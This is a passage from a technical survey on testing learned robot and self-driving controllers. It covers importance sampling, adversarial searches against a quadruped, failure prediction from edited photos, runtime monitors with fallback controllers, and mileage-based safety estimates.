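|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | −3 cm | −0.5 cm | pass | −0.17, minus the penalty |
| 60 cm | 40 cm | 70 cm | collision | −26.0 |
| 0 cm | 40 cm | 40 cm | collision | −8.0 |
| 16 cm | 32 cm | 40 cm | collision | −6.4 |

No collision scores higher than the one in the last row. It is about five times as likely as a single bump of 40 cm, and more than 300 million times as likely as bumps of 60 and 40 cm. Testing the robot with one hard shove at a time would not have covered it.

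### Estimating how often failures occur

Knowing the most likely failure does not tell the engineer how common failures are. Importance sampling estimates this by making failures common on purpose and then correcting for it. The program draws disturbances $\mathbf{x}$ from a proposal distribution $q$, under which failures are frequent, instead of the realistic distribution $p$. It gives each run $i$ a weight $w_i$, adds up the weights of the runs that failed (the set $F$) and divides by the total number of runs $N$:

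$$w_i = \frac{p(\mathbf{x}_i)}{q(\mathbf{x}_i)}, \qquad \hat P_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in F} w_i.$$

The weight makes each failure count for less, by as much as the proposal exaggerated its probability.

For the aisle, a good proposal centers the two bumps on 16 and 32 cm and keeps the standard deviation of 10. Half of the simulated robots then hit the post. The weight is $e^{6.4-0.32d}$, so a collision at d = 40 cm counts as 0.0017 of a failure. The weighted average approaches the true probability of about 0.00017. About 400 runs give a standard error of 10 percent, whereas random sampling would need about 580,000.

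The ideal proposal distribution for importance sampling would produce only failures, in proportion to how likely they are, but constructing it requires knowing the failure probability being estimated. According to Corso and colleagues, algorithms approximate it in stages. The cross-entropy method, for example, keeps the runs that came closest to failing, fits a new proposal distribution to them and repeats.

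A bad proposal can give a wrong estimate without any warning. Suppose a second post on the left doubles the true failure rate. With the proposal above, a collision on the left would turn up about four times in 10 trillion runs, so the estimate would be half the true rate, and the runs would agree with one another. The estimate also depends on the realistic distribution $p$. If the standard deviation of real bumps is 15 cm instead of 10, the robot hits the right-hand post about 50 times as often as estimated, and more simulated runs would not reveal the error.

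Estimating the failure probability also uncovers failures, so it can serve all three tasks, according to *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023). Falsification alone tends to converge on a single failure, such as the most severe one, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024).

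### Failures that random tests missed

Uesato and colleagues had only a pass or a fail from each run, with no score for near misses. A policy fails often early in training, and they assumed that the finished policy would fail in related ways. They therefore trained a second network on the training records to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions. These were the shape of the track for a simulated car and the initial pose for the humanoid. The search drew many starting conditions from the ordinary distribution and ran only the one with the highest predicted risk, repeating this until the policy failed.

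The table gives the number of runs needed to find one failure, as the median over five policies with the range in brackets.

| Task | Random tests | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Drive without hitting a wall | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 5 (3–11) |
| Stand without falling | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 33 (19–56) |

For the humanoid, training the predictor took 70 minutes and the search took about 6 minutes, compared with 77 hours for random tests. Importance sampling, with a proposal distribution based on the predictor, took 15,000 runs instead of 510,000 to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95 percent confidence.

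The team also tried to pick the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid policy. In the random evaluation, 36 of them never failed, so its results could not be used to rank those 36. Choosing by the importance-sampling estimates gave a policy that was more than three times as robust.

The researchers limited the search to conditions from the training distribution, so these results are about interpolation. The policy had clean test scores even though it could fail under conditions it might have met in training. The method also depends on finished policies failing in the same ways as unfinished ones. If a policy develops a new weakness late in training, the predictor has no examples of it and may send the search elsewhere.

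### Small disturbances that bring down a strong quadruped

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, extended the search beyond the conditions covered in training. They used reinforcement learning to train adversaries against walking policies for ANYmal, the four-legged robot that Lee and colleagues had tested in mud. Each adversary earned reward when the robot tilted, shook or overloaded its motors, and lost reward for every time step the robot stayed up.

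Shi and colleagues first attacked a simple policy without cameras, walking on flat ground in simulation. The adversary could push the body with up to 100 newtons in each horizontal direction. Four standard tests with the same limits, including constant pushes, strong pushes in random directions and short impacts, caused no falls in 1,000 trials. The adversary made the robot fall every time. The researchers also gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to attack the robot with joysticks, and three made it fall. Against those three, the robot lasted between 4.0 and 11.5 seconds on average, while a version of the adversary with limits similar to a human's needed 1.4 seconds to make it fall.

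The second target was a much stronger policy that received a map of the ground and had run in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge. The adversary could interfere in three ways:

- It could change the commanded speed, by up to 0.5 m/s.
- It could add an error of up to 3 degrees to the robot's estimate of its own tilt.
- It could push on the feet with up to 15 newtons.

The designers knew about all three disturbances. None made the robot fall on its own, but any two together did, as with the two moderate bumps in the aisle.

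Because nobody can apply exact forces to a real robot's feet, the team used only false commands and tilt errors on the real ANYmal. As in simulation, the robot lost its balance on flat ground when the tilt errors reached 3 degrees but not when they stayed within 2. The team measured errors of nearly 3 degrees while the robot walked on a flat indoor floor, and errors are larger on slippery ground. But the adversary picks the worst sequence of errors, and its reward ignores how probable that sequence is. The experiment therefore shows that realistic errors can topple the robot, but not how often they would.

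The team then retrained the policy in simulation, with the adversary replacing the usual random disturbances in 5 percent of cases. New adversaries could not make the robot fall, in simulation or in the real world, even with tilt errors of up to 5 degrees. The average error in following speed commands changed by less than 0.01 m/s on every terrain tested, so the retraining barely affected performance, whereas many of the wide training ranges reduced it.

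The retrained policy also did better in conditions that the adversary could not create. On a wet whiteboard and on a soft mattress, the original policy quickly lost its balance when disturbed, and the retrained one recovered. This is evidence that fixing weaknesses found by a search also helps with unmodeled factors. But it comes from a few filmed demonstrations, and the adversary's pushes on the feet resemble slipping, so the whiteboard may not have been an entirely new kind of disturbance.

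In a separate test of ordinary randomization, the team trained a policy with random pushes of up to 100 newtons that changed five times a second. It survived stronger attacks than a policy trained without the pushes, but an adversary with the same limit still brought it down. Random pushes rarely occur in the most damaging order, so a policy can train on the right range of forces without encountering the worst sequences.

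In another experiment, the team trained a policy with pushes only from the front or back, within 45 degrees of the line of travel. An adversary that could push from any direction soon made the robot fall by pushing it to one side. After retraining, the robot resisted pushes to that side, but a second adversary made it fall by pushing it to the other. A second round of retraining fixed that too. The search exposed the lack of sideways pushes in training because it covered a wider range of directions. However, it found only one weakness at a time, and each round of retraining fixed little more than that weakness.

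### Predicting failures from edited photographs

Simulator searches are less useful for robots that rely on cameras, because a realistic visual copy of a new place can take months to build. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures from photographs instead. They tested two policies that controlled a robot arm picking up objects. The policies had learned by imitating more than 3,000 demonstrations on a pink table under fixed lighting, and both succeeded in about 65 percent of trials under those conditions.

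The researchers chose twelve changes: three colors of light, three colors of table, four distracting objects, a person standing nearby and a different table height. For each change, an image-editing model altered 100 photographs from the robot's cameras according to a written instruction, such as "add a person close to the table". A second model discarded edits that did not match the instruction.

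Their program then measured how unfamiliar each edited picture was to the policy by comparing the policy's internal representation of it with those of training pictures. It flagged pictures whose representations were too far from the training ones. The researchers set the threshold so that the program flagged 35 percent of ordinary pictures, the same as the policy's ordinary failure rate. The predicted success rate under a change is the share of pictures the program does not flag, so if it flags 90 of 100 pictures of a raised table, the predicted rate is 10 percent.

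To check the predictions, Majumdar and colleagues ran the real arm at least 20 times under each change, for more than 500 trials. The predicted success rates differed from the measured ones by 0.10 on average for one policy and 0.19 for the other. The researchers describe these errors as roughly what chance would produce with so few trials. With 20 trials, even a perfect prediction would be off by up to about 0.09 on average, so that description is fair for the first policy, but the second policy's error is about twice that limit.

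The ranking of the changes is probably more useful than the exact rates. For one policy, changing the table height by a few centimeters cut success from about 65 percent to about 10 percent, while a person standing close to the table made almost no difference. A designer might well have guessed the opposite, because the training objects had lain in many places on the table. The researchers then collected about an hour of new demonstrations under each of the three conditions with the worst predicted success. After further training, success rose two- to sevenfold under those conditions and two- to fivefold under other lights and table colors for which they had collected no data.

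The method can only detect changes that appear in a picture. A can filled with sand looks the same but weighs more, so the program predicts no loss. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest simulation for such hidden factors. They also note that editing the lighting left shadows unchanged, and that an added object could have different shapes in the two camera views.

### Simulated failures replayed on a test track

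A failure found in simulation might come from errors in the simulator, since an optimizer can use anything that lowers the score. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) checked this in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* with a real automated car, a Lincoln running the open-source driving software Apollo. They built a detailed digital copy of a test track in California. In the test, the car turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated and walked on.

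Only three numbers varied: how long the pedestrian waited before starting (7 to 15 seconds), how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating (4 to 7 m), and how long the hesitation lasted (1 to 3 seconds). The car failed if its center came within 2.5 m of the pedestrian's. That happened in 2 percent of 1,294 simulated cases drawn at random from these ranges. The researchers selected seven cases and ran each several times on the track, with a dummy on a motorized platform as the pedestrian.

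| Result in simulation | Cases | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, surrounded by safe cases | 2 | 5 | 0 |

On the track, the car failed in 5 of 8 runs of cases that had failed in simulation, including one in which it hit the dummy, and passed in 14 of 15 runs of cases that had passed in simulation. The search was useful for choosing track tests, because seven cases picked at random would have had an 87 percent chance of including no simulated failure. The track tests took eight people half a day to set up and another half day to run.

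Eight runs from only two cases are too few to give a precise rate, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 92 percent. The track results also varied a lot between runs of the same case. In one safe case, the closest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 m. In another, the simulated car stayed at least 5.9 m away, but the real car once came within 1.9 m.

The 93.3 percent is less reassuring than it appears, because simulated passes were about 49 times as common as simulated failures. If 62.5 percent of the simulated failures are real, they account for about 16 unsafe cases. The 1,268 simulated passes would include more unsafe cases than that if only 1.3 percent of them were unsafe on the track. The 15 runs are too few to rule out that rate, so most of the real failures could be among the cases that passed in simulation.

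The researchers replayed the logs and found why the car had failed. In one run, Apollo had not detected the pedestrian for at least a second before the collision. In another, it predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the remaining four, it alternated between yielding and overtaking. These were weaknesses in the software that nobody had written into the test, and they appeared under a foreseen condition.

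### What the search space leaves out

Each of these searches covered only the conditions its designers had built into it. The simulated pedestrian could hesitate for 2.7 seconds after walking 4.5 m, but could not turn back, run or drop a bag. The adversary against ANYmal could combine a bad command with a tilt error, but could not tie a cord around a leg. An optimizer can find combinations of modeled factors and weaknesses in the controller that nobody foresaw, but it cannot test a factor for which the simulator has no variable.

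The first reply to this objection is that the search space does not have to list every cause of failure. Pushes on the feet can stand in for stones, roots and slippery patches, just as random torques stood in for unmodeled physics when Cha and colleagues trained their humanoid. Both methods are limited by the size of the forces they apply. An adversary that can push with only 15 newtons cannot reproduce a cord that holds a leg with 200 newtons.

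A more ambitious response is to make the search space much richer. Scenic, the language Fremont and colleagues used for their test, can describe a whole family of road scenes in a few lines, and a program draws specific scenes from that description. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) deals with OpenSCENARIO DSL, another such language. Engineers distinguish four levels of scenario, from functional to concrete. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a pedestrian hesitates while crossing", and a concrete one fixes every number. Automation is good at choosing numbers from given ranges, but a person still has to think of scenarios like the hesitating pedestrian.

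Learned generators widen the range of conditions a search can express, because they do not need a variable for each factor. Someone who can describe a condition in a sentence can test it. The image editor that Majumdar and colleagues used was trained on pictures, and could add a trash can or a person without anyone having modeled either. Similar systems now generate rare road scenes for self-driving cars.

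Automated methods can extend the set of factors tested, but the set remains limited. Majumdar and colleagues, whose twelve factors were chosen by people, suggest a program that starts from the factors with the worst predictions and tries similar ones. This would test more factors, but only ones close to those already listed. A generator that proposed its own scenes would remove that restriction, but it would still favor whatever was common in its training data, and an edited photograph does not show how an object moves or how heavy it is. Searching a richer space also takes more runs, and nobody knows how probable a generated scene is, so adaptive stress testing and importance sampling would lack the distribution $p$ they depend on.

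### When a search finds nothing

Formal verification can prove that a mathematical model of the system has no failures. According to Corso and colleagues, a black-box search may need an enormous or even infinite number of runs to show the same. If the tests are drawn independently at random from a distribution, an engineer can still calculate an upper limit on the failure rate for that distribution. An optimizer's tests are not random draws, so finding no failures with an optimizer does not provide such a limit.

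Searches have missed failures. Shi and colleagues first gave their adversary the obvious goal of minimizing the walking policy's reward. The robot followed commands badly but never fell, and the adversary made it fall only when given a reward designed around falling. When they searched with one kind of disturbance, they also found no failures in a policy that fell under two kinds combined. Uesato and colleagues searched by replaying every situation in which the humanoid had failed during training. One finished policy handled all of those situations but still fell in others.

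A failed search is better evidence of robustness if the same method has found failures in a similar controller. Adversaries could not topple the retrained ANYmal, which is good evidence of improvement because the same training procedure had produced an adversary that toppled the original. Repeating the search with different starting points and rewards also helps, because each search by Shi and colleagues tended to settle on one kind of attack. Using other rewards, they found attacks that made the body hit a leg or overloaded a knee motor.

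Engineers can also measure coverage, which is how evenly the tests fill the space of disturbances or the set of states that the system can reach. One measure is the size of the largest region without a test. Filling the space quickly becomes impractical as parameters are added, because testing every combination of five values for each of ten parameters takes 9.8 million runs. Even full coverage includes only the declared disturbances. For example, if the warehouse robot learns to correct the first bump completely, only the second one affects its position at the post. In this small example, that proves that no pair of bumps of up to 35 cm can cause a collision, but the proof does not cover a third bump just before the post or a strap hanging from the post.

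## Tests of runtime monitors and fallback controllers

Training and automated search both miss some dangers, so engineers can add two safeguards that work while the robot is running. A runtime monitor is a program that watches the controller and raises an alarm when conditions look wrong. A fallback controller is a simpler or more cautious controller that takes over after the alarm. With both, the robot doesn't need to have trained for every condition if the monitor detects the dangerous ones in time and the fallback can handle them.

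### A capable controller and a trusted one

The standard design is the Simplex architecture. Sha (2001), in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, questioned the common belief that building software in diverse ways makes it robust, and proposed using simple software to control complex software. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a system that switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one, gaining the features of the first while keeping the safety of the second. The lecture slides *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, based on Sha's own, also include a safety check that decides which controller's output reaches the machine.

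Sorting a list shows how this works. Suppose nobody can prove that a fast, complicated sorting program is correct. A short checking program tests whether its output is in order and contains the same items as the input. If the test fails, a slow program that is simple enough to prove correct sorts the list again. The list always ends up sorted, even if the fast program has errors that nobody imagined.

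A robot cannot repeat a fall and get it right, so the switch has to happen while the simple controller can still recover. Suppose the warehouse robot's fallback is to brake. If the robot moves at speed $v$, its brakes respond after a time $t_r$ and the floor has friction coefficient $\mu$, the fallback can avoid a person at distance $d$ only if

$$d > v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}.$$

At 2 m/s, with a response time of 0.1 seconds and a friction coefficient of 0.4, the limit is 0.71 m. A monitor that takes over control just before the robot crosses this limit prevents the collision even if the learned policy's commands are badly wrong.

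Simplex removes the need to trust the capable controller, but the designer still has to trust the fallback and the switching rule, which assumes a value for friction. If the robot brakes at 0.71 m on the wet loading ramp, where the coefficient is 0.2, it hits the person at about 1.4 m/s. The designer could assume the lower friction everywhere and switch at 1.22 m, but the robot would then brake needlessly more often on dry floors.

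The braking rule is easy to write because the danger is easy to describe. To detect dangers that are harder to describe, such as soft ground or a snagged leg, engineers usually compute a score from sensor readings and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. Four kinds of score are common.

### Distance from training observations

The simplest approach is to measure how far the current observation is from those in training. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, compared several such scores on robot arms that had learned tasks by imitating demonstrations. One compresses each observation, groups the training observations into 64 clusters, and computes

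$$D(o)=\min_{k}\lVert z(o)-c_k\rVert,$$

where $z(o)$ is the compressed observation and $c_k$ is the center of cluster $k$.

Their new score usually worked better. They trained a network to turn familiar observations into random noise, with each number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The score is the sum of the squares of the network's outputs. In one of their tasks an observation contains 274 numbers, so a familiar one should score around 274. An unfamiliar observation tends to produce outputs unlike the noise and score much higher.

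The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a method for setting limits from a sample without assuming a particular distribution. In its basic form, an engineer records $N$ successful runs and sorts the highest score from each, from lowest to highest. For a false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the score in position $(N+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. With 19 runs and a rate of 5 percent, that is the 19th score, the highest. If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new run has a 5 percent chance of exceeding the threshold.

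Using the highest score of each run matters because a false alarm can occur at any step. A monitor with an independent 5 percent chance of a false alarm at each of 100 steps would raise at least one in more than 99 percent of runs. Xu and colleagues refined the method in FAIL-Detect by letting the threshold change during the task, since some stages normally produce higher scores than others. FAIL-Detect needs data only from successful runs, so nobody has to list or stage the possible failures.

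The monitor was tested on four simulated tasks, including putting a square nut on a peg and passing a hammer between two arms, with and without raising the camera by 10 cm partway through. It was also tested on two real robot arms that folded a towel and wiped up a spill. Performance was measured by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures that the monitor flagged and the share of successes that it did not flag. Guessing gives 50 percent. With the best-performing failure score chosen separately for each test, balanced accuracy averaged about 76 percent in simulation and 74 percent on the real arms. These averages are somewhat optimistic, because a designer has to choose one score before seeing the results.

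The alarms usually came before a successful run would have finished. That is early enough to stop a robot that is folding a towel badly, but not necessarily before the mistake. In the examples Xu and colleagues illustrate, the score jumped as the nut slipped from the gripper or as the arms dropped the hammer. A walking robot needs its alarm before it starts to fall, so computing time also matters. The new score took about 0.04 seconds per step, while an earlier method that compares batches of 256 predicted action sequences took 1.45 seconds. A robot walking at 2 m/s covers 2.9 m in 1.45 seconds.

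The false-alarm guarantee did not hold in unfamiliar scenes, where monitors are most needed. When the researchers crumpled the towel or changed its color, most scores performed worse with the original threshold, and some flagged nearly every run, including successful ones. Recalibrating on successes from the changed scene helped, but that requires someone to have already watched the robot succeed there. Xu and colleagues point out that many of the flagged successes were slow or jerky and perhaps deserved an alarm.

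Scores of this type miss factors that leave the observations unchanged, as do the predictions that Majumdar and colleagues made from edited photographs. FAIL-Detect also uses only the two latest observations, so it could miss a motor that weakens gradually while each reading still looks normal. Xu and colleagues found that the learned scores sometimes relied on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, and made little use of the camera images.

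### Disagreement among models

Several models trained on the same data tend to agree where they had plenty of data and to differ elsewhere. Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, applied this to critics, the networks that estimate future reward. For $N$ critics, the score is the variance of their estimates $Q_i$:

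$$\sigma^2=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(Q_i-\bar Q\big)^2.$$

If five critics estimate 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102, the variance is 2. If they estimate 60, 80, 100, 120 and 140, the average is the same but the variance is 800.

Danesh and colleagues deliberately made the difference larger. They trained the critics to be accurate on data from the current training ranges and added a term that pushed them away from the right answer on data from slightly wider ranges. They then recorded the variance in 100 familiar runs and set the threshold at the edge of the interval that holds 95 percent of them, which should flag roughly one familiar run in twenty.

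The method uses this score before deployment, to decide whether the training ranges are wide enough:

1. A cautious policy that is already known to be safe collects a small set of data on the real robot.
2. A program computes the critics' variance on that data.
3. If the variance is above the threshold, the program widens a training range, continues training in simulation, and checks again.
4. When the variance falls below the threshold, the new policy may run on the real robot.

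The test on ANYmal used ten real runs of a default policy. When training varied the added body mass between −1 and 1 kg, the variance was too high. After the researchers widened the range to between −3 and 3 kg and trained the policy a little more, it passed. They widened the friction range in the same way. The approved policy then walked on concrete, carpet and coated terrazzo for 60 seconds at a time, carried a 3 kg load, and completed every trial.

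These trials show that the approved policy worked, but not that the rejected one would have failed, since it had walked stably in simulation. The stronger evidence comes from a simulated four-legged robot that the researchers ran in the changed environment whether or not it had passed the check. As they widened the ranges, the variance fell and the robot's reward rose. They report detection as plots of variance, so there is no detection rate to compare with FAIL-Detect's.

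The method is a sensible compromise between narrow and wide ranges, because it stops widening them once the critics largely agree on the real data. Isaac Gym's default range for this robot, −5 to 5 kg, is wider than the one the method chose. But the method varies one known parameter at a time. If the variance among critics never falls, Danesh and colleagues advise stopping and reconsidering the ranges or the data, so persistently high variance might be a useful sign of structural mismatch. Low variance is weaker evidence of a good match, since critics trained in the same simulator can all make the same mistake. SPiDR, which penalizes disagreement among randomized simulators during training, has the same weakness.

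Disagreement among policies can also trigger a stop, and *Learning When to Stop* (2026) proves how well this can work. Its learner has recordings of an expert's states and actions in the training environment, but only the same expert's states in the new environment. In driving, the recordings from the new environment might be dashcam video from a new city, which shows where cars went but not how the drivers steered.

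Many candidate policies fit the training demonstrations equally well. The robot runs one of them, $\pi_0$, and consults a small set of others, called validators. It stops at the first step $h$ at which a validator would have acted differently in the current state $s_h$:

$$\tau=\min\{h:\ \pi(s_h)\neq\pi_0(s_h)\ \text{for some validator } \pi\}.$$

For policies that choose actions at random, the program instead adds up the differences between their action probabilities and stops when the total exceeds a threshold $\theta$. Many small disagreements can then trigger a stop even if no single one would.

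A symmetry argument shows why a few validators are enough. Suppose the true expert and $K$ validators are all random draws from the same pool of candidates. Each of these $K+1$ policies is equally likely to be the first to disagree with $\pi_0$, so the probability that the expert disagrees before every validator is at most $1/(K+1)$. With 19 validators, that is at most 5 percent. The paper uses game theory to extend the argument to an expert who is not a random draw.

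For deterministic policies, the paper proves limits on how often the robot stops in the training environment and on how much more cost it incurs than the expert would before it stops in the new one. With $n$ recordings of each kind and $|\Pi|$ candidate policies, both limits shrink roughly as $\sqrt{\log|\Pi|/n}$, with the extra cost measured relative to the largest possible cost of a run. If the robot hands control to the expert instead of stopping, the cost limit covers the whole run, so the robot cannot often reach an unrecoverable state before the handover. This is a statistical form of Simplex's requirement to switch while recovery is still possible.

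The dynamics may change arbitrarily, but the proof needs recordings of an expert coping with the change, which nobody has for a change nobody anticipated. The proof also assumes that the expert's actions depend only on states the robot can observe, although the paper relaxes other conditions, such as the expert being among the candidate policies. Unless the change is small, the proof does not limit how often the robot stops in the new environment, so a robot that always stopped immediately would satisfy it.

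The paper demonstrates its method in LunarLander, a simple spacecraft simulation. The training environment had no wind, and the test environment added a steady wind and a stronger initial push. In 20 repetitions, each with 30 recordings from both environments, a suitable threshold led to almost no handovers without wind and many with it. Handing control to the expert improved landing performance in the wind. A faster approximate method chose the three validators, so the theorem does not strictly apply to this test.

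### Errors in predicting the next state

A monitor can also check whether the robot's body moves as expected. The designer trains a model $\hat f$ to predict the next state from the current state and action, and the score is the prediction error:

$$e_t=\lVert s_{t+1}-\hat f(s_t,a_t)\rVert.$$

Conformal calibration again sets the threshold from the largest error in each successful run. *Learning When to Stop* cites Haider and colleagues (2023), who use probabilistic dynamics models to detect unfamiliar conditions.

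This score suits missing physics, because a missing effect changes how the body responds even when the readings look ordinary. For example, suppose the toy controller is steering a robot to the middle of an aisle and the robot is 10 cm off center, which is common in training. The controller trained on the narrow range commands a 9.9 cm correction. Robots in that range carry out 80 to 120 percent of a command, so they end up at most 2 cm from the predicted position. A robot with the unmodeled one-step delay does not move at first, so its error is 9.9 cm and the monitor detects the delay after one step.

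If the monitor must accept everything varied in training as normal, a wider training range makes it less able to detect anything else. The controller trained on the wide range commands a 7.9 cm correction, and robots within that range deviate from the prediction by up to 7.1 cm. The delayed robot deviates by 7.9 cm, so a little sensor noise could hide the delay. A model that first learns from recent steps how its particular robot responds could use a tighter threshold.

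Prediction errors reveal a problem only after it affects the robot. A glass door causes no error until the robot walks into it. Small errors in the same direction can also add up while each stays below the threshold. A drift of 1 cm per step takes the robot half a meter off course in 50 steps. A monitor that adds up the errors, as the validators add up their disagreements, would detect the drift.

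### Predicting a collision

The fourth kind of score estimates whether the current policy is heading for failure. In *Agile But Safe*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built one for a Unitree Go1 that runs between obstacles at up to 3.1 m/s. A fast policy normally controls the robot, and a recovery policy takes over when the score is too high.

The score is a reach-avoid value. Let $\zeta(s)$ be positive if the robot has collided in state $s$, and let $l(s)$ be zero or less if it has reached its goal. The value under the fast policy is

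$$V(s)=\max\big\{\zeta(s),\ \min\{l(s),\,V(s')\}\big\},$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The inner minimum is zero or less if the robot is at its goal or will get there from the next state. The outer maximum makes the value positive if the robot has collided, whatever comes later. A value of zero or less therefore means that the fast policy will reach the goal without a collision.

He and colleagues recorded the fast policy in 200,000 simulated runs and trained a network to estimate this value from the robot's velocity, the position of the goal, and the distances to obstacles in 11 directions. In training they also raised $\zeta$ gradually over the ten steps before each collision, so the network would learn to give some warning. Without this change, the robot collided in 14.7 percent of simulated runs instead of 5.7 percent.

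The recovery policy takes over when the estimate reaches −0.05 or more. A program then uses the same network to find a velocity that brings the estimate back below −0.05 while taking the robot as close to the goal as possible, and the recovery policy tries to move at that velocity. He and colleagues chose the threshold by hand to allow for errors in the network, so it has no guaranteed false-alarm rate. Thresholds between −0.001 and −0.1 gave similar results.

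The table shows results from simulated tests with eight obstacles in a 5.5 by 4 m area, which was more crowded than in most of the training. Each policy had 10,000 runs. Each row averages three policies, except the last, which shows a single policy trained under a limit on collisions.

| System | Reached the goal | Collided | Ran out of time | Average speed in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
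| Fast policy alone | 77.3% | 21.7% | 1.0% | 2.39 m/s |
| Fast policy with monitor and recovery | 79.1% | 5.7% | 15.2% | 2.08 m/s |
| Single policy with a collision limit | 77.4% | 9.1% | 13.5% | 1.41 m/s |

The monitor and recovery policy prevented about three quarters of the collisions, lowering the collision rate by 16 percentage points. Most of the rescued robots did not reach the goal in time, however, and the timeout rate rose by 14 points. That is a good trade when a collision could hurt someone or break the robot. Speed fell by 13 percent, much less than with the single cautious policy. On the real Go1, the full system succeeded in 9 or 10 of 10 runs at each of three sites. Its only collision in a dim corridor happened because the image-processing network missed an object.

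The value predicts how the fast policy will do, whereas the original Simplex rule depends on what the fallback can still do. The alarm could therefore come when the recovery policy can no longer keep the robot safe. He and colleagues note that this can happen when an object approaches faster than the recovery policy can move. The network also learned from runs among stationary obstacles with friction between 0.4 and 1.1, and it does not take friction as an input. On ice, it might rate a sharp turn as safe until the robot was already sliding.

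The system also depended on randomization. The fast policy trained only among cylinders, and the real robot sometimes trembled near walls. Replacing some of the measured distances with random ones during training fixed this, although the simulator still contained no walls. Without the random torques of Campanaro and colleagues, the running robot hit the ground with its head. Both examples suggest that the right kind of variation can protect against a factor missing from the simulator. The monitor then dealt with the remaining collisions.

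### Judging the whole robot

A monitor that scores well at detection does not necessarily make a robot safer. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) argue in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that roboticists should judge how competent the whole robot is in unfamiliar conditions, whereas machine-learning research often studies the learned model in isolation. On this view, a model's error matters only through its effect on the robot's behavior, and a correct alarm does not help if the fallback it triggers makes things worse.

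Suppose the warehouse robot's monitor has a balanced accuracy of 76 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, which means it detects 57 percent of failures. If 10 of every 1,000 patrols would go wrong, it raises about 6 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so roughly nine alarms in ten are false. If the fallback prevents the accident after 80 percent of the correct alarms, it prevents 4.6 accidents per 1,000 patrols. But if switching to the fallback on a false alarm causes an accident more than about 9 percent of the time, the robot is safer without the monitor.

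Few of the published tests measure all these quantities together. FAIL-Detect has no fallback, so its results cover only alarms. Agile But Safe reports collisions, timeouts and speed for the complete system, which is closer to what Sinha and colleagues recommend. However, it does not separate false alarms from necessary ones.

### How much a monitor can do about the unknown

Researchers test monitors on changes they thought of, such as a raised camera, a green towel, wind or extra mass. FAIL-Detect partly addresses this by setting its threshold from successful runs alone, without a list of failures, but this calibration controls only false alarms. A monitor that ignored the sensors and raised an alarm at random in 5 percent of runs would meet the same guarantee, and would detect 5 percent of failures. A real monitor's detection rate for failures caused by an unknown factor depends on whether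 that factor happens to affect its score.

Harmless changes can also cause alarms. When the cleaning robot had to use a green towel instead of the white and gray ones from training, one of the two policies still succeeded in 76 percent of 50 runs. A monitor that raised an alarm at every green towel would have been wrong in 38 of them. Scores tied to the outcome, such as the reach-avoid value, should cause fewer of these false alarms than scores that measure novelty. A milder response also reduces the delay from a false alarm. A robot that slows down on unfamiliar carpet loses a few seconds, whereas one that shuts down has to wait for a person.

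A dangerous change that looks ordinary is harder to detect. In the two warehouses with the packing strap, the sensor readings are identical until the robot pulls, so before then a monitor must raise an alarm in both or in neither.

A monitor can still help after the first tug. When the leg stops moving, the prediction error jumps, and the fallback makes the robot stand still and call for help. That is the right response in warehouse B, with the loaded rack. In warehouse A it leaves the robot trapped, but the only loss is time. The same fallback therefore works in both warehouses, as long as waiting is never disastrous and the first tug is gentle enough to leave the rack standing. The second condition is a reason to limit how hard the robot may pull before the monitor has checked the result.

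Waiting can be disastrous for some machines. A quadruped in mid-stride on a staircase falls if its motors switch off, and a drone needs working motors to hover. Even a car that stops safely can block a road, as robotaxis did during a power outage. The usual solution is a fallback controller with its own skills. The recovery policy in Agile But Safe keeps the robot moving and steers it away from obstacles, and He et al. allowed its knees to touch the ground so that it could brake as hard as possible. Designers can also restrict the robot in advance, for example by limiting its speed on stairs so that it can always finish the step and stand.

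A skilled fallback is harder to trust than a simple one, though. Sha's design relies on a fallback simple enough to check thoroughly, but the recovery policy is a neural network trained in the same simulator as the fast policy, with the same range of friction. A floor more slippery than that range could make both policies fail at once. Lowering the body to the ground takes much less skill and is probably a better last resort for the warehouse robot on a level floor, but on the wet loading ramp the robot might still slide to the bottom.

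## What simulated miles show about self-driving cars

Coverage is a bigger problem for self-driving cars than for walking robots, because a car with an unacceptably high rate of fatal crashes may still have very few during testing. Developers therefore rely heavily on simulation. A driving simulator varies scenarios much as domain randomization varies parameters. One run might include a cyclist and the next a truck that stops suddenly, with speeds and distances drawn from ranges. The designers choose what can vary, so a clean record in simulation covers only the kinds of event they included, either directly or through the data they used.

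### How many real miles it takes

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. The calculation is the one that limited the warehouse robot's rate of falls, with miles in place of patrols. For 95 percent confidence, the distance without a death has to be

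$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-1.09\times10^{-8})}\approx\frac{3}{1.09\times10^{-8}}\approx 275\text{ million miles}.$$

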